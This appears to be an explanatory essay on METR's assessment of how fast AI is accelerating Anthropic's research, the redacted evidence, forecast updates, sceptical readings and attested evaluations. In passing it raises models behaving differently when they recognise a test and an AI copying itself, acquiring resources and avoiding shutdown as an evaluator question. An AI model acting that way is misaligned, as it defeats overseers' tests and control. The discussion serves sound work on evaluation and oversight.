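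| A company's models are improving twice as fast as before | Scores of all its models, including unreleased ones | Whether higher scores mean better work outside tests |
| AI caused most of that speed-up | Data on staff, computing power and use of AI | What would have happened without AI |
| AI will outperform the best human researchers in 2027 | Trends and models of progress | Whether it will happen |

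Nobody can verify a forecast before its date arrives, though a signature can prove who made it and when, and the forecaster's past results can show whether to take it seriously. The claim about what caused the speed-up is harder to classify because it concerns the past but depends on a comparison with a company that did the same research without AI, and no such company exists.

A company's safety rules can mix observations and forecasts. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it by observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and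 what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. An outsider with enough access could check an observation, but for an expectation they could check only whether the company really holds it and on what grounds.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 staff members and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

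METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

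The main evidence that remains public is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine scores on many tests into one number.

| Estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving | Multiple of its earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Growth in AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth in AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
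| Growth with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for such tests than other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, but still considers the central finding significant.

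METR's access also revealed a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it had published. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

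Nobody had forged or altered anything, so a signature on the public report would have been valid without revealing any of this. Someone had to compare the two versions to discover it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

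### Reasons to trust or distrust METR

Because the best evidence is secret, a reader's view of the result depends heavily on their view of METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data. It has also had partnerships with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

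METR disclosed these facts itself, and it has criticised Anthropic before. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the same risks, METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

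This criticism should reassure someone who fears that METR is too close to the companies. It should do less for someone who thinks METR is inclined to find danger, because a finding that progress is faster than Anthropic admitted fits that suspicion. For this reader, METR's agreement that the July models posed little catastrophic risk is more persuasive. So is the fact that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

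METR could also tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato wrote for the team that none of the redactions had affected its conclusions. Readers of the 2026 assessment know they are relying on METR for much more.

An AI built by one of the parties also does some of the checking in this dispute. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Claude, Anthropic's model, checked the mathematics, and no one other than Kwa did. This is a small worry for a published calculation, since anyone can repeat it. It would be a larger worry if an AI judged secret evidence, especially as people tend to follow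 an AI's wrong verdicts as well as its right ones.

### The estimate that moved the forecasts

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its AI timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call METR's report the biggest single source of the change. They now all think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Previously the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50 per cent chance of this before 2029. They also give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

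They were surprised by how much of the speed-up METR attributes to AI. They estimate that METR's report implies AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In forecasts published less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. When they kept only the model's scenarios that matched the new figure, half produced a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

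The 1.7 combines a measurement with a guess. It can be roughly reproduced by assuming that AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. If AI accounted for only 40 per cent, the result would be 2^0.4, or 1.32, close to the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz. Much of the surprise therefore depends on the 80 per cent figure. METR calls that figure substantially uncertain and, as Cotra points out, could not publish its reasons for it.

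The group had relied on METR before. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward their forecasts for fully automated coding, partly because of METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Their forecasts hardly changed in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They evidently trust METR, and a verifier's conclusion changed their views a lot even though they could not see most of the evidence. Someone who does not trust METR should change their views much less.

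Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI caused most of the speed-up, and that METR would say so with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. METR's report should raise the reader's belief to 63 per cent. If the reader also thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that METR would have said so whatever it found, belief should reach only 42 per cent. The forecast should move less than the belief. If the reader gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a 50 per cent chance if AI caused the speed-up and 10 per cent if it didn't, the forecast starts at 22 per cent. It should rise to 35 per cent in the first case and 27 in the second. (All these numbers are invented.)

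Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, calls it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She estimates how much AI must be speeding up each researcher for overall progress to double. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research is faster, so her final guess is about ten times, with wide uncertainty.

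Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to support Cotra's figure. But METR's criticism of the February survey is a reason for caution about such reports. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the question from an earlier staff survey and how long respondents spent answering it. Publishing these details should do the company little harm, because they would hardly help a competitor.

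### How sceptics read the same evidence

The sceptical replies mostly accept that METR's figures are genuine and dispute what they mean. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation for the speed-up. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale trial and error to work through problems in steps. Nobody credited AI agents with that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025, so the cause may have been the same training method, which Anthropic adopted later.

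METR partly agrees, saying that factors other than AI probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration. It attributes most of the *current* acceleration to AI, which is compatible with a different cause a year ago. The evidence that could decide between these accounts is largely redacted. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) comments on the report and quotes an Anthropic researcher whose favoured interpretation appears in public only as "[redacted non-AI factor]", so a sceptic can see that someone inside the company prefers another explanation, but not what it is.

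dprkay also asked Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, to redraw METR's graph in several ways. One version, with a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models appeared, fits a pace 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached about twice the old pace, though the pattern could also be noise. Redrawing a graph is a real check, but it can test only the part of METR's case that METR could publish.

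Mowshowitz changed his mind little for the opposite reason. He had already expected a speed-up of this size, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated one of at least 1.5 times in its published documentation for Opus 5.5. People can therefore change their minds little after a sound check because they already agreed with its result.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but he is only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point. The reported doubling rules out the view that a fixed supply of computing power already prevents extra labour from speeding up research, but shortages of computing power could still slow progress later. He says automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and he doubts that society could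 handle that.

### What sustained argument achieved

These commentators already followed the subject closely, and several of them worry about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has tested whether long debate brings together people who start further apart. In its 2022 tournament, 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, forecast risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another over several months. The median AI expert gave AI about a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 0.4 per cent. Neither group changed the other's views much.

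Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20.

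The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. So a good part of the dispute seems to be about how soon such effects could occur, which may be why evidence about the speed of progress attracts so much attention.

The gap can also survive when both sides respond to evidence in the same way. Suppose an evaluator reports something alarming that is ten times (an invented figure) as probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the worried group should move from 20 to 71 per cent, and the sceptics from 0.12 to 1.2 per cent. Both groups multiply their odds by ten, but the gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70. Evidence ten times as probable if no catastrophe is coming would instead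 bring the worried group down to 2.4 per cent and nearly close the gap. Measuring convergence in percentage points can therefore miss a good deal of learning.

In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, but that shared mistake does not settle which group is right about extinction.

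### What an attested evaluation would prove

Part of the trust that readers now have to place in METR and Anthropic could be replaced by hardware or cryptography. In an "attested" evaluation, a computer chip vouches for what it ran:

1. The company publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training. The evaluator publishes a hash of the test and the marking program.
2. The company loads everything into a protected part of a processor, which is designed so that even the machine's owner can't see or alter what runs there.
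3. The chip hashes what it has loaded and runs the test. It then signs a report of the hashes and the score, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hashes with the published ones.

If the chip is sound, this proves that the stated test ran on the stated model and gave the stated score, while the weights and questions stay secret. A zero-knowledge proof establishes the same thing mathematically without relying on the chip's manufacturer, but it takes far more computing than the test itself, which makes it hard to use with very large models.

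An attested score can still mislead. The hash does not show that customers use the same model, unless the company also attests the service it sells. A company could run the test many times and publish only the best result. If a run has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, 20 runs have a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass, so every run has to be recorded on a public list that the company can't edit. The model may have seen the questions in training, or may behave differently when it recognises a test. Readers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has found a way to break into the protected area.

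Attestation could have helped with part of METR's case by letting Anthropic prove the AECI scores of its unreleased models without revealing the models. But the 80 per cent came from judgements about interviews, staffing and what would have happened without AI, which attestation cannot verify. An attested record of computing jobs might have supported the check that Anthropic dropped, although someone would still have had to decide which jobs counted as safety research.

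### What other fields suggest

Most of the controlled evidence on verification concerns news, elections and advertising, so applying it to AI is an inference. METR's readers were not randomly assigned, and other news about AI came out at the same time.

A check of one company will plausibly change beliefs about that company more than about the industry, because election audits raised confidence in the audited place but not elsewhere. Caution about extending the findings to the industry would be reasonable here too, since METR examined only Anthropic and its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Readers will also plausibly give too little thought to the redactions, as receivers did with silence in laboratory games. But Anthropic had an honest reason not to disclose its methods, so the redactions are weaker evidence of something embarrassing than an unexplained silence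 would be.

If distrust of the verifier is the main obstacle, the two sides could choose verifiers together before anyone sees the data. For example, Anthropic could give a sceptic such as nostalgebraist the same confidential access as METR, after both had written down which results would point to AI and which to a better training method. The flat-Earth trip to Antarctica shows why the predictions should come first. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could obtain the redacted evidence without the company's consent, but many people would distrust whichever party ran the hearing.

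Researchers could test some of this directly by giving people METR's conclusion alone, the conclusion with the public evidence, or an unrelated text, and varying whether the conclusion comes from METR, Anthropic or a known sceptic. They would need to ask separately about the speed-up, its cause, the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher and the risk of catastrophe. The Arizona fact-check suggests that answers about the speed-up would move most, with answers about the risk of catastrophe hardly moving.
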